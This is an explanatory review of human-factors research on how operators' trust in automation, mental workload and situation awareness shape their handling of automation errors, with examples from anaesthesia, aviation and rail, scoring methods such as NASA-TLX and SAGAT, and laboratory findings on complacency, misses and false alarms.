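# How trust in automation, workload and situation awareness affect operators' handling of automation errors

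## Automation errors, the operator's task, and the three states

Airline pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, railway signallers and a growing number of drivers spend much of their time watching a machine do work that people once did by hand. The machine may be an autopilot, a drug pump or a program that only gives advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define automation broadly enough to include all of these, as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The person in charge, called the operator, starts the machine, monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have long tried to explain why operators sometimes fail to step in, or step in badly. The three recurring explanations all concern the operator's state at the time: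 how much they trust the machine, how much mental work they are doing, and how well they understand what is going on.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about industrial process plants, is the classic statement of the difficulty. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't. These are mostly monitoring and taking over, and automation makes both harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may take over and send the plant into oscillation like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator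 who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A good automatic controller can make monitoring harder. If it compensates for a growing fault, it keeps the readings steady and hides the fault until it is too late to correct.

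### Errors, breakdowns, misses and false alarms

Automation errors are harder to notice than automation breakdowns. An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If the pump shuts itself off and sounds an alarm, that is an automation breakdown, and the nurse knows at once that the drug has to be delivered some other way. If the pump keeps running behind a normal-looking screen but delivers five times the set dose, that is an automation error, and nobody knows until somebody checks. A pump that shuts off silently with its display still lit also counts as an error, since it still appears to work. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground.

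Researchers often use "automation failure" for both errors and breakdowns. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that there is confusion over which failures fairly test theories about operators because so little has been written about the term. It also reviews three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition. This confusion matters because breakdowns are usually obvious, so an experiment that uses only breakdowns measures how well people take over but gives little evidence about how well they notice problems.

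Alarms and other detectors can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm when there is none. Misses hurt operators who don't act while the automation is silent, which is called reliance, and false alarms hurt those who act when it alerts or advises, which is called compliance. Designers can reduce one kind of error by changing the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but this increases the other. When dangerous events are rare, false alarms will usually outnumber true ones even with a good detector. Suppose one pair of aircraft in a thousand is on course to come too close, and a detector catches 99 percent of such pairs but wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. In a thousand pairs, it will flag about one real conflict and ten safe pairs, so a controller who answers every alert will do so needlessly about ten times in eleven.

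Hospital infusion pumps can produce many such signals. In *Principles of infusion pump safety*, West et al. (2025) counted 112,875 upstream occlusion events (signals of a blockage on the supply side of the pump) in 389,604 infusion starts at one large health system within six months, a rate of 29 percent. Staff could not clear some of the alarms. The health system's oversight team prompted a national recall.

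### Detecting, explaining and correcting

In a 2014 systematic review, McBride, Rogers and Fisk call the operator's job error management and divide it into detecting, understanding and correcting the error. The operator may correct an error by overriding one output of the machine, or by switching the machine off and taking over. A heart surgery case reconstructed in the 1994 book *Behind Human Error* shows how loosely connected these steps can be.

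During a coronary bypass operation, the patient's systolic blood pressure rose above 160, and a physician started sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers it, through one of five computer-controlled infusion devices. The device sounded an alarm indicating that no drug was flowing, which was correct because a valve in the tubing was closed. The physician opened the valve and restarted the device. Nobody knew that the device had been assembled in a way that would let the drug flow freely once the valve was open. The sensor detected flow by registering drops, so it could not detect the continuous stream, and the device repeated the same alarm while the drug poured in. The device had raised a false alarm about a blockage and missed an overdose at the same time.

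The team quickly noticed that the patient's blood pressure was falling but did not detect the device's error. The physician pressed the button marked "off", which cut the power but left the drug running, and systolic pressure fell below 60.

The operators could not explain the fall in blood pressure. When they searched for causes, they saw that the device was off and ruled it out as the cause. Its sensor obscured the drip chamber, an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag, and the tubes were hard to trace because several devices sat side by side.

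The team still corrected the problem. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated injections of two drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team moved the patient rapidly on to bypass. The drugs were ideal against a large dose of nitroprusside, although the team did not know that they were treating one. They turned their attention to the fluid bags only when someone went to hang a new bag beside them. The patient came to no lasting harm. An experimenter who scored this case by the patient's outcome would record a success, but asking the physicians what the device was doing would have shown that they did not know.

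How soon people detect an error depends a good deal on how visible its effects are. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes 1960s experiments in which people performed a manual tracking task and the experimenters suddenly changed the strength or direction of the controlled system's response. Detection times varied widely. In one study, people quickly noticed reversals in direction and increases in strength, apparently because these soon produced a large tracking error if left uncorrected.

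McBride and colleagues sort the influences on error management into properties of the automation, the person and the task, plus "emergent" variables, which arise when a particular person does a particular task with a particular machine. Trust, workload and situation awareness are emergent in this sense. They are not fixed traits of the operator, and each can change within minutes.

### Trust, and why it is not reliance

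Lee and See define trust as the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Reliance is the action, and trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust an autopilot and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on automation.

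People also keep using automation that they do not especially trust. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed railway signallers about ARS, an automatic route-setting system, and found that their overall trust in it was neutral. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, strongly disagreed that it works well in disruption, and mostly considered it less competent than themselves. They still did not disable it, so a researcher who looked only at whether ARS was switched on would have overestimated their trust.

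Reliance and compliance are behaviours, so an experimenter can count them by observation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres, participants followed the advice on 75.3 percent of trials when it was right and on 56.6 percent when it was wrong. They followed good advice more often than bad, so they were not following it blindly. However, these percentages do not distinguish participants who trusted the aid from those who doubted it but had no better idea.

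Researchers have to measure the attitude itself by asking operators about it. Many use the Jian scale, published in 2000, on which respondents rate twelve statements about the system from 1 to 7, such as that it is reliable or that they are wary of it. Other studies use a single rating, which is cruder but can track changes in trust during a simulated shift, when answering twelve items every few minutes would be impractical.

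*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 air traffic control study, reports both within-person and between-person effects of trust and workload, each per one-unit step on the rating scale. Within-person effects are based on how far a controller's rating departs from his or her own average, while between-person effects are based on how far that average differs from other controllers' averages. A controller who generally trusts the system more than others do can still trust it less than usual on a particular day.

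High trust is not in itself desirable. Lee and See use calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do; overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust falls short of it. They also define resolution as how far trust changes when capability changes. Resolution is poor, for example, when a nurse trusts a pump that fails once in fifty infusions about as much as one that fails once in ten thousand. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or occasions. The signallers' trust was quite specific, since they trusted ARS in normal running but not in disruption.

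### Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. It has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The operator rates each from 0 to 100. A higher rating on the performance subscale means worse performance, so higher ratings indicate more load on all six subscales.

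The operator then sees all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a subscale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The score is

TLX = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

An invented controller after a busy session might produce these figures:

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
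|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. According to NASA's manual, the weights account for differences in what people mean by workload and in where a task's load comes from. Physical effort, for example, hardly matters to someone at a screen, so its weight can be zero. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers often skip the weighting and average the six ratings. That would give the controller above a score of about 52, so anyone comparing scores across studies needs to know which version each study used.

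The scale's original documentation was also thin by present standards. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database of questionnaires, lists a test of validity (whether the scale measures what it should) for Hart's 1986 publication, but no figure for reliability (whether it measures consistently). Operators normally fill in the TLX after the task, so a single score can cover forty quiet minutes and two frantic ones. Some researchers therefore add a secondary task and measure how far performance on it drops, or record heart activity and pupil size.

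### Situation awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the heart operation, these would have meant seeing the nitroprusside bag empty, connecting that with the falling blood pressure, and expecting the pressure to keep falling for as long as the drug ran. The physicians were well aware of the falling pressure but not of the automation itself. An operator can have either kind of awareness without the other.

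The best-known objective measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, such as which aircraft are climbing, which two will come closest and what mode the autopilot is in. The answers are then checked against the computer's record of the true state. The method needs a simulator because a real operation or flight can't be frozen. It also interrupts the task and relies on memory, and operators may learn what to look at before the next freeze.

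Self-rating is easier to carry out and works almost anywhere. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, for instance, operators rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood what was happening. The weakness of self-rating is that people cannot report a fact they do not know they have missed. If the physicians in the operating room had been asked during a freeze whether any nitroprusside was flowing, they would have wrongly said no, yet they might have given themselves good marks on a rating scale. *Behind Human Error* describes simulator research in which a scenario exposed gaps in pilots' understanding of the cockpit automation. Afterward, the pilots said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Self-ratings probably measure confidence, which is also useful to know about, more than awareness.

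Researchers measure these three states together, although critics dispute whether they are sound scientific concepts. In a 2026 experiment, the US Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) put 24 Army aviators through four sessions of a multitasking test. It measured their trust in the automation, their workload (using ratings, heart recordings and pupil size) and their situation awareness (using SAGAT).

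### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The operator's task also depends on how much of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the framework that most later experiments use. It divides a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate separately. In air traffic control, where the job is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, the stages might look like this:

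| Stage | What the automation does | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Picks out the aircraft in the sector and shows their height and speed | An aircraft appears at the wrong height |
| Analyse information | Projects the flight paths and flags pairs that will come too close | A real conflict goes unflagged, or a safe pair gets a flag |
| Choose an action | Recommends that one aircraft climb | The climb leads into the path of a third aircraft |
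| Carry out the action | Sends the instruction to the cockpit | The instruction goes to the wrong aircraft |

Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority, and these degrees of authority are called levels of automation. MITRE reprints a well-known scale of levels for choosing an action. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the next three, it offers a complete set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the controller approves, and at the sixth, it acts unless the controller objects within a limited time. At higher levels it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the controller afterwards. The other stages have levels too. For example, a conflict detector might draw every projected path and leave the judgement to the controller, or show only the pairs it classifies as dangerous.

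Degree of automation combines stages and levels into one ordering. A system that flags conflicts and recommends a solution has a higher degree than one that only flags them, because it also covers a later stage. A system that sends its solution unless the controller objects has a higher degree than one that waits for approval. The framework can't rank some pairs, such as a design that does all the conflict analysis but offers no advice and one that does a little analysis and lists a few possible manoeuvres. Degree is also only a rank, so one system can't be described as twice as automated as another. The widely tested claim that more automation makes operators worse at handling its failures therefore leaves open how much worse a given increase in degree will make them.

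## Theories of how trust, workload and awareness shape error handling

A testable theory of error handling must predict whether more trust, workload or awareness makes an operator better or worse at dealing with an error. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave a reason to expect this to be difficult. Trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but the factors interact, and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict. The main theories agree that awareness helps and mostly agree that trust can hurt, but two of them predict opposite effects for workload.

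### Trust as a guide to reliance

In Lee and See's account, trust takes the place of direct supervision because automation is often too complex to understand fully and does too much to watch all the time. Operators form beliefs about the machine from its displays, their experience and colleagues' gossip. These beliefs shape their trust, which affects whether they rely on the machine. Relying on it gives them more experience of it, which changes their beliefs again. But operators who have stopped using a machine see little of what it does and have few chances to learn that it has improved, so their beliefs may not change.

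The information can concern the machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why the designers built it). The kind of information operators have affects when they expect errors. A signaller who knows that a route-setting program follows the planned timetable can expect trouble as soon as trains run late, whereas one who knows only that the program usually works has no reason to trust it less until it goes wrong.

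In this account, harm comes from a mismatch between trust and capability. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. The account therefore predicts that more trust helps people use a machine well until trust exceeds what the machine can do, and does harm beyond that point.

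Trust calibration is hard to test because it concerns many occasions, and experimenters usually score only the few on which the automation errs. Suppose a conflict detector is right 999 times in 1,000. A controller whose trust is perfectly calibrated will trust the detector a great deal and may well miss the one error. A controller who distrusts it will probably catch the error but will also make 999 needless checks. If the experimenter scores only the error, distrust looks better. A finding that trusting operators miss more errors is therefore weak evidence that they trusted too much.

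The direction of the relationship between trust and error detection may also differ within and between people. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers 18.7 percent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. If so, a drop in trust could help a person catch an error, even though people who are generally more trusting do not miss more errors.

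Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thinks the model fits a fairly narrow kind of work, in which a supervisor decides whether to accept a machine's signals. For more autonomous systems in less controlled settings, Chiou expects more to depend on how people's and machines' decisions affect each other and on whether their values align.

### Attention moved to other tasks

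Lee and See explain why an operator might check less, but not what the operator does instead. Parasuraman and Manzey focus on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated complacency as a monitoring problem and automation bias as a separate decision-making problem, but Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of studies and proposed one model for the two.

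In air traffic control, for example, a conflict detector might perform well for weeks. The controller's attention might then shift to talking to pilots and handing aircraft over to the next sector, because these jobs stall unless somebody does them, while conflict detection runs by itself. When the detector misses a conflict, the controller may be looking elsewhere, or may glance at the two aircraft without working out where they are going. With an advisory system, the controller may read the recommendation without attending to the flight data that would contradict it.

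Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Trust and workload should therefore interact, with high trust impairing error detection most when operators are busy and little when they have no other task. An experiment with a single task could then find no effect of trust and still be consistent with the theory. More competing work should also worsen detection. Operators with better situation awareness should detect more errors, but mostly because awareness reflects where they have already directed their attention.

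### Falling out of the loop

Endsley's account concerns what the operator knows when an error occurs. An operator who controls a process by hand is "in the loop", acting, seeing the result and acting again. Automation takes the operator out of the loop in several ways. Operators who expect the automation to work monitor it less. They also watch instead of acting, and people tend to remember a situation better when they have made the decisions themselves. The feedback may change too, for instance when a designer replaces raw readings with a summary or removes the feel of the controls. Manual skill also fades over months or years, as Bainbridge described.

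Endsley's three levels of awareness match the steps of error management fairly well. An operator who has not perceived the relevant facts will detect the error late. One who has perceived them without understanding them may reach the wrong explanation, as the physicians did in the heart operation. One who cannot project what happens next may choose a correction that comes too late or creates a new problem. Awareness should matter after an obvious breakdown too, since an alarm signals that the machine has failed but doesn't show where every aircraft is.

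The theories consistently predict that operators with better situation awareness handle automation errors better. Endsley's account also holds that automation leads to poor takeovers by reducing awareness. If this is right, equally skilled operators with equal awareness should handle an error about equally well, whatever the degree of automation.

Under this account, a higher workload could either improve or worsen error handling. Automation often lowers both workload and situation awareness, so researchers may find that operators with little to do handle errors badly even if the light workload itself does no harm.

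### Too much work and too little

Overload theories assume that mental capacity is limited. Early versions treated it as a single pool of resources, so any demanding task left less for the others. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe the multiple resource theory that has largely replaced this view. It divides capacity by sense (such as sight and hearing), by stage of processing (perceiving, thinking and acting) and by whether the material is spatial or verbal. Performance falls when tasks overload any one of these resources. A controller watching a radar screen can therefore listen to a pilot more easily than read a text message.

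The American psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory. His *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) presents a computational version for predicting when combined tasks will overload a person, and applies it to data from simulated driving. A stricter theory, from the psychologist Harold Pashler, puts the bottleneck at choosing a response. While a controller is deciding how to answer one pilot, the decision about an alert has to wait, even if the controller heard the alert clearly.

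According to overload theories, operators handle automation errors worse as their workload rises. But if visual and auditory tasks draw on separate mental resources, the size of this effect should depend on the kind of workload. The NASA-TLX does not separate visual from auditory demand, so two controllers who both score 66 might differ a lot in how much visual attention they have left.

Underload theories predict that operators handle errors better as workload rises, at least up to a point. Wang and Pinto note evidence that low workload also degrades performance. Two reasons to expect this are boredom and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on how long people can effectively watch a quiet display. Some psychologists also suggest that mental capacity shrinks when a task demands little, leaving the operator with less capacity than usual in a sudden emergency.

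Both theories can be true if performance peaks at a moderate workload. Adding workload would then worsen performance on a busy task and improve it on a quiet one, and an experiment that mixed the two might find no effect. But a theorist who doesn't say in advance where the peak lies can fit any of these results.

An error can also turn underload into overload within seconds, so a single workload rating taken afterwards mixes the two. How operators handle errors can in turn affect their workload. Careful checking takes effort, so a conscientious operator may report more workload and catch more errors, while an error that is hard to fix raises workload by itself.

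### Checking as a rational choice

None of these accounts settles how often an operator ought to check. A simple expected-value rule does, if one can supply the numbers. An operator should check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the automation has made an error, d is the chance that a check will catch it, L is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of checking, including whatever other work has to wait. The rule assumes that catching the error prevents the whole loss. L and c must be in the same units, such as minutes of staff time or money.

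With d = 0.9, L = 500 and c = 1, a check is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × 500 = 0.45 if the automation errs once in 1,000 runs, which is less than c. Checking 10,000 runs would cost 10,000 and save 4,500 by catching 9 of the 10 expected errors. If the automation errs once in 100 runs, and the other values stay the same, a check is worth 4.5, and 10,000 checks would catch 90 errors and save 45,000. Checking breaks even at p = 1 ÷ 450, or one error in 450 runs.

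The operator's states affect different parts of the rule. Trust is, roughly, the operator's belief that p is low. Workload raises c, because a busy person gives up more to make a check, and may lower d if the check is hurried. Awareness raises d, since someone who knows what the machine ought to be doing will more often recognise that it isn't doing it. These invented cases show how much each can matter:

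| Case | p | d | L | c | Value of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automation | 0.001 | 0.9 | 500 | 1 | 0.45 | No |
| Less reliable automation | 0.01 | 0.9 | 500 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Less reliable, operator busy | 0.01 | 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 4.5 | No |
| Less reliable, operator barely understands it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Reliable, much higher stakes | 0.001 | 0.9 | 50,000 | 1 | 45 | Yes |

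An operator who skips the check in the top row will miss an error about once in 1,000 runs. This is not complacency under the definition used here, because the operator checked as often as the reliability and the stakes warranted, though a colleague or investigator may well call it that. Skipping the same check is complacent if p is really 0.01 and the operator has reason to know it. Because the missed error looks identical in both cases, a researcher has to count the checks and compare the number with a standard to tell them apart.

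What the operator could have known also matters, because reliability is hard to learn from experience. Automation that errs once in 100 runs on average has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 runs without an error, and about a 5 percent chance of completing 300. The operator would have to check every run thoroughly to know that none contained an error. Operators who have stopped checking learn almost nothing about reliability unless an error does visible damage.

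Setting the standard is harder than the formula suggests. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy in their model did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas the simple rule depends on it directly. So which operators count as complacent depends partly on how the modeller assigns costs.

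Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which fits the usual account of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. A nurse does most of the work of checking an infusion pump, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error, so a choice that makes sense for a hurried nurse may be a bad one for the hospital.

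### Do the concepts explain anything?

Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety in complex systems, doubted that trust, workload and situation awareness belong in a scientific theory. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. The reasoning is circular when complacency is used to explain why a crew missed an error and the missed error is used as evidence that the crew was complacent.

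Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that explanations such as complacency and loss of awareness cannot be proved false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, a missed warning can be attributed to complacency if the crew was relaxed or to lost awareness if the crew was frantic, and neither explanation can be shown to be wrong. They proposed that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

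Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. They argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and that each is distinct from performance. An operator can understand a situation and still handle it badly, or recover from it by luck. They also argued that a concept such as workload is not a statement of fact and so cannot be true or false, but that predictions based on such concepts can be false. One such prediction is that controllers with better awareness before a failure will resolve the conflict sooner.

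The reply answers the charge of circularity well if researchers measure the state before the error, or at least independently of the outcome. It does little to help an investigator who infers lost awareness from a crash. Being able to measure a state also doesn't show that it causes anything. Wang and Pinto point out that different measures of workload often disagree. If a pilot's ratings rise while the heart recordings stay flat, the theory needs a way to decide which one reflects workload. Wang and Pinto still find these hidden states useful in engineering models, though they accept that the states are hard to define precisely and that their status is controversial.

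The expected-value rule partly meets Dekker and Hollnagel's demand. It replaces the label "complacent" with the number of checks an operator makes, the automation's reliability and two costs, and a critic can dispute each one separately.

The argument continued in 2024, when de Winter and Eisma again accused the field of using invalid concepts, arguing in part that measures of awareness correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the earlier critique. "Debunked" seems too strong, since whether these measures predict performance is an empirical question that a reply about definitions could not settle.

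Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen the critics' objection in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts and their variability as a fault to remove. They describe operating-room staff who could get a new patient monitor to work only through an elaborate routine before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up every time. A researcher who asks only what operators lacked when things went wrong would overlook this kind of work, which keeps many errors from mattering.

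*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to a later article by Dekker, keeps the concept of situation awareness but holds that systems rather than people lose it. In the heart operation, for example, no one person had all the facts needed to explain the falling pressure. On this view, one operator's score on an awareness test may predict little, and researchers should ask whether the right information reached the right person in time.

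### The predictions compared

In the table, a plus sign means that a higher level of the state should make an operator better at handling an error, and a minus sign means that it should make the operator worse.

| Account | Trust | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | − once trust exceeds capability | No sign of its own, but can keep trust from becoming reliance | No sign of its own |
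| Attention moved to other tasks | −, mainly in busy operators | − if it comes from competing tasks | + |
| Out of the loop | −, through less monitoring | No fixed sign | +, including after breakdowns |
| Overload | No prediction | −, depending on the kind of load | No prediction |
| Underload | No prediction | + up to a moderate level | No prediction |
| Rational checking | −, through a lower estimate of p | −, through a higher c and perhaps a lower d | +, through a higher d |
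| Folk-model objection | Explains nothing if inferred from the outcome | Same | Same |
| Awareness as a property of systems | No prediction | No prediction | Weak for one operator, + for people and equipment together |

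## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation that sometimes errs

If complacency comes from attention moving to other tasks, people should monitor automation well only when they have no other work to do. The classic test of this is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for faults.

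Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, later used a version of the task at NASA. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four engine gauges went out of limits. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the automation corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed the fault, an error rather than a breakdown, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge.

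For one group of participants, the automation detected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For a second group, it detected 9 of the 16, and for a third, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant-reliability automation detected substantially fewer of its misses than those with variable-reliability automation. According to Prinzel, the two constant-reliability groups did equally poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check in proportion to the risk, since automation that misses 7 of 16 faults needs much closer watching than automation that misses 2.

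When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people detected the automation's misses very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. So people could read the gauges well enough, but they missed many of the automation's errors when they had other work to do and the automation behaved the same way throughout. A 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, recounted by Prinzel, is consistent with this. Participants monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, with no other task and with an aid that failed once early and once late. They were slow to respond to the first failure but responded faster to the second.

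Later experiments also found a difference between constant and variable reliability. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and still found poor monitoring under constant reliability, so the gauges' position was not the main cause. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training and again found more complacency when reliability was constant and high.

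Prinzel repeated the comparison with 30 people, most of them student pilots, and scored them with

A′ = [P(hit) + 1 − P(false alarm)] ÷ 2,

where P(hit) is the share of the automation's misses that a participant caught. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.77 under constant reliability and 0.86 under variable reliability. If the participants raised no false alarms, those scores correspond to catching about 54 and 71 percent of the misses.

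### First errors and rare errors

Even the better automation in these experiments missed a fault every five minutes on average, so participants soon learned that it erred. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman reduced the number of failures to one per session and found that people doing several tasks were less likely to catch it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether people flying a simulated aircraft by hand could detect a single failure over three sessions. They found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse when the displays were more mentally demanding.

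First failures are hard to study because each participant can have only one, which yields a single yes-or-no result per person. Suppose 10 of 20 people in one group catch the error and 15 of 20 in another. The difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Experimenters can get more data by planting more errors, but people may behave differently after they have met the first one.

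In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a process with an aid that identified faults. The groups differed in how long they had worked with the aid before it failed, and in whether the failure was their first or second. Experiencing a failure had a stronger effect than working with the aid without trouble, which is one reason to show trainees some errors.

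The type of error an aid makes first also affects people's performance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated environmental control system with an aid that was correct for several trials. The aid then gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate and raised their workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The missing advice was closer to a breakdown, because a person who gets no advice at least knows that there is a diagnosis to make.

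Good advice can also make bad advice harder to reject. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to find one object among 48 in a room. Some searches came with a cue, which was an arrow pointing to the object, a small map or a picture of the object. For half the participants the cue was wrong on 17 percent of trials. An unaided search takes about

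a + nT ÷ 2

seconds, where n is the number of other objects, T is the time to reject one of them, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The division by two is there because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. A correct arrow reduces this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, perfect cueing reduced search time from 10 seconds to 5.

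When people searched for a target using augmented-reality cues, an arrow and a map helped more than a picture of the target. But when cues were wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without examining the object it indicated. A picture stays in view, so searchers can compare it with the object, while searchers using an arrow have only a fading memory of the target.

### Misses and false alarms

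In the gauge-monitoring experiments, the automation's only errors were misses. In principle, an aid's misses should make operators rely less on its silence, and its false alarms should make them comply less with its alerts. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value went out of range. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

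One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60 percent of trials but made opposite errors. Sensitivity in the table measures how well people told real faults from normal readings, where zero is chance performance. The response times are for faults that the aid correctly announced or, in the group without an aid, the corresponding faults.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Sensitivity | Response time (seconds) |
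|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

The students knew which kind of error to expect. Those with the miss-prone aid could and did trust every alert, responding as quickly as the students with the perfect aid. They did not trust the aid when it gave no alert, and went along with only 5 percent of its misses. Their tracking suffered as a result, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the students with a perfect aid or none.

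Students whose aid was prone to false alarms could safely assume nothing was wrong when it was silent, but its alerts were right only 40 times in 72. These students took about four times as long as the perfect-aid group to respond to true alerts, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and still accepted 35 percent of the false ones. They also tracked badly while the aid was silent, with an average error of 243, which suggests that they were watching the gauge unnecessarily. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

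Eye movements support this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while flying simulated drones with similar aids. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary of that experiment, frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the raw data and away from their other tasks.

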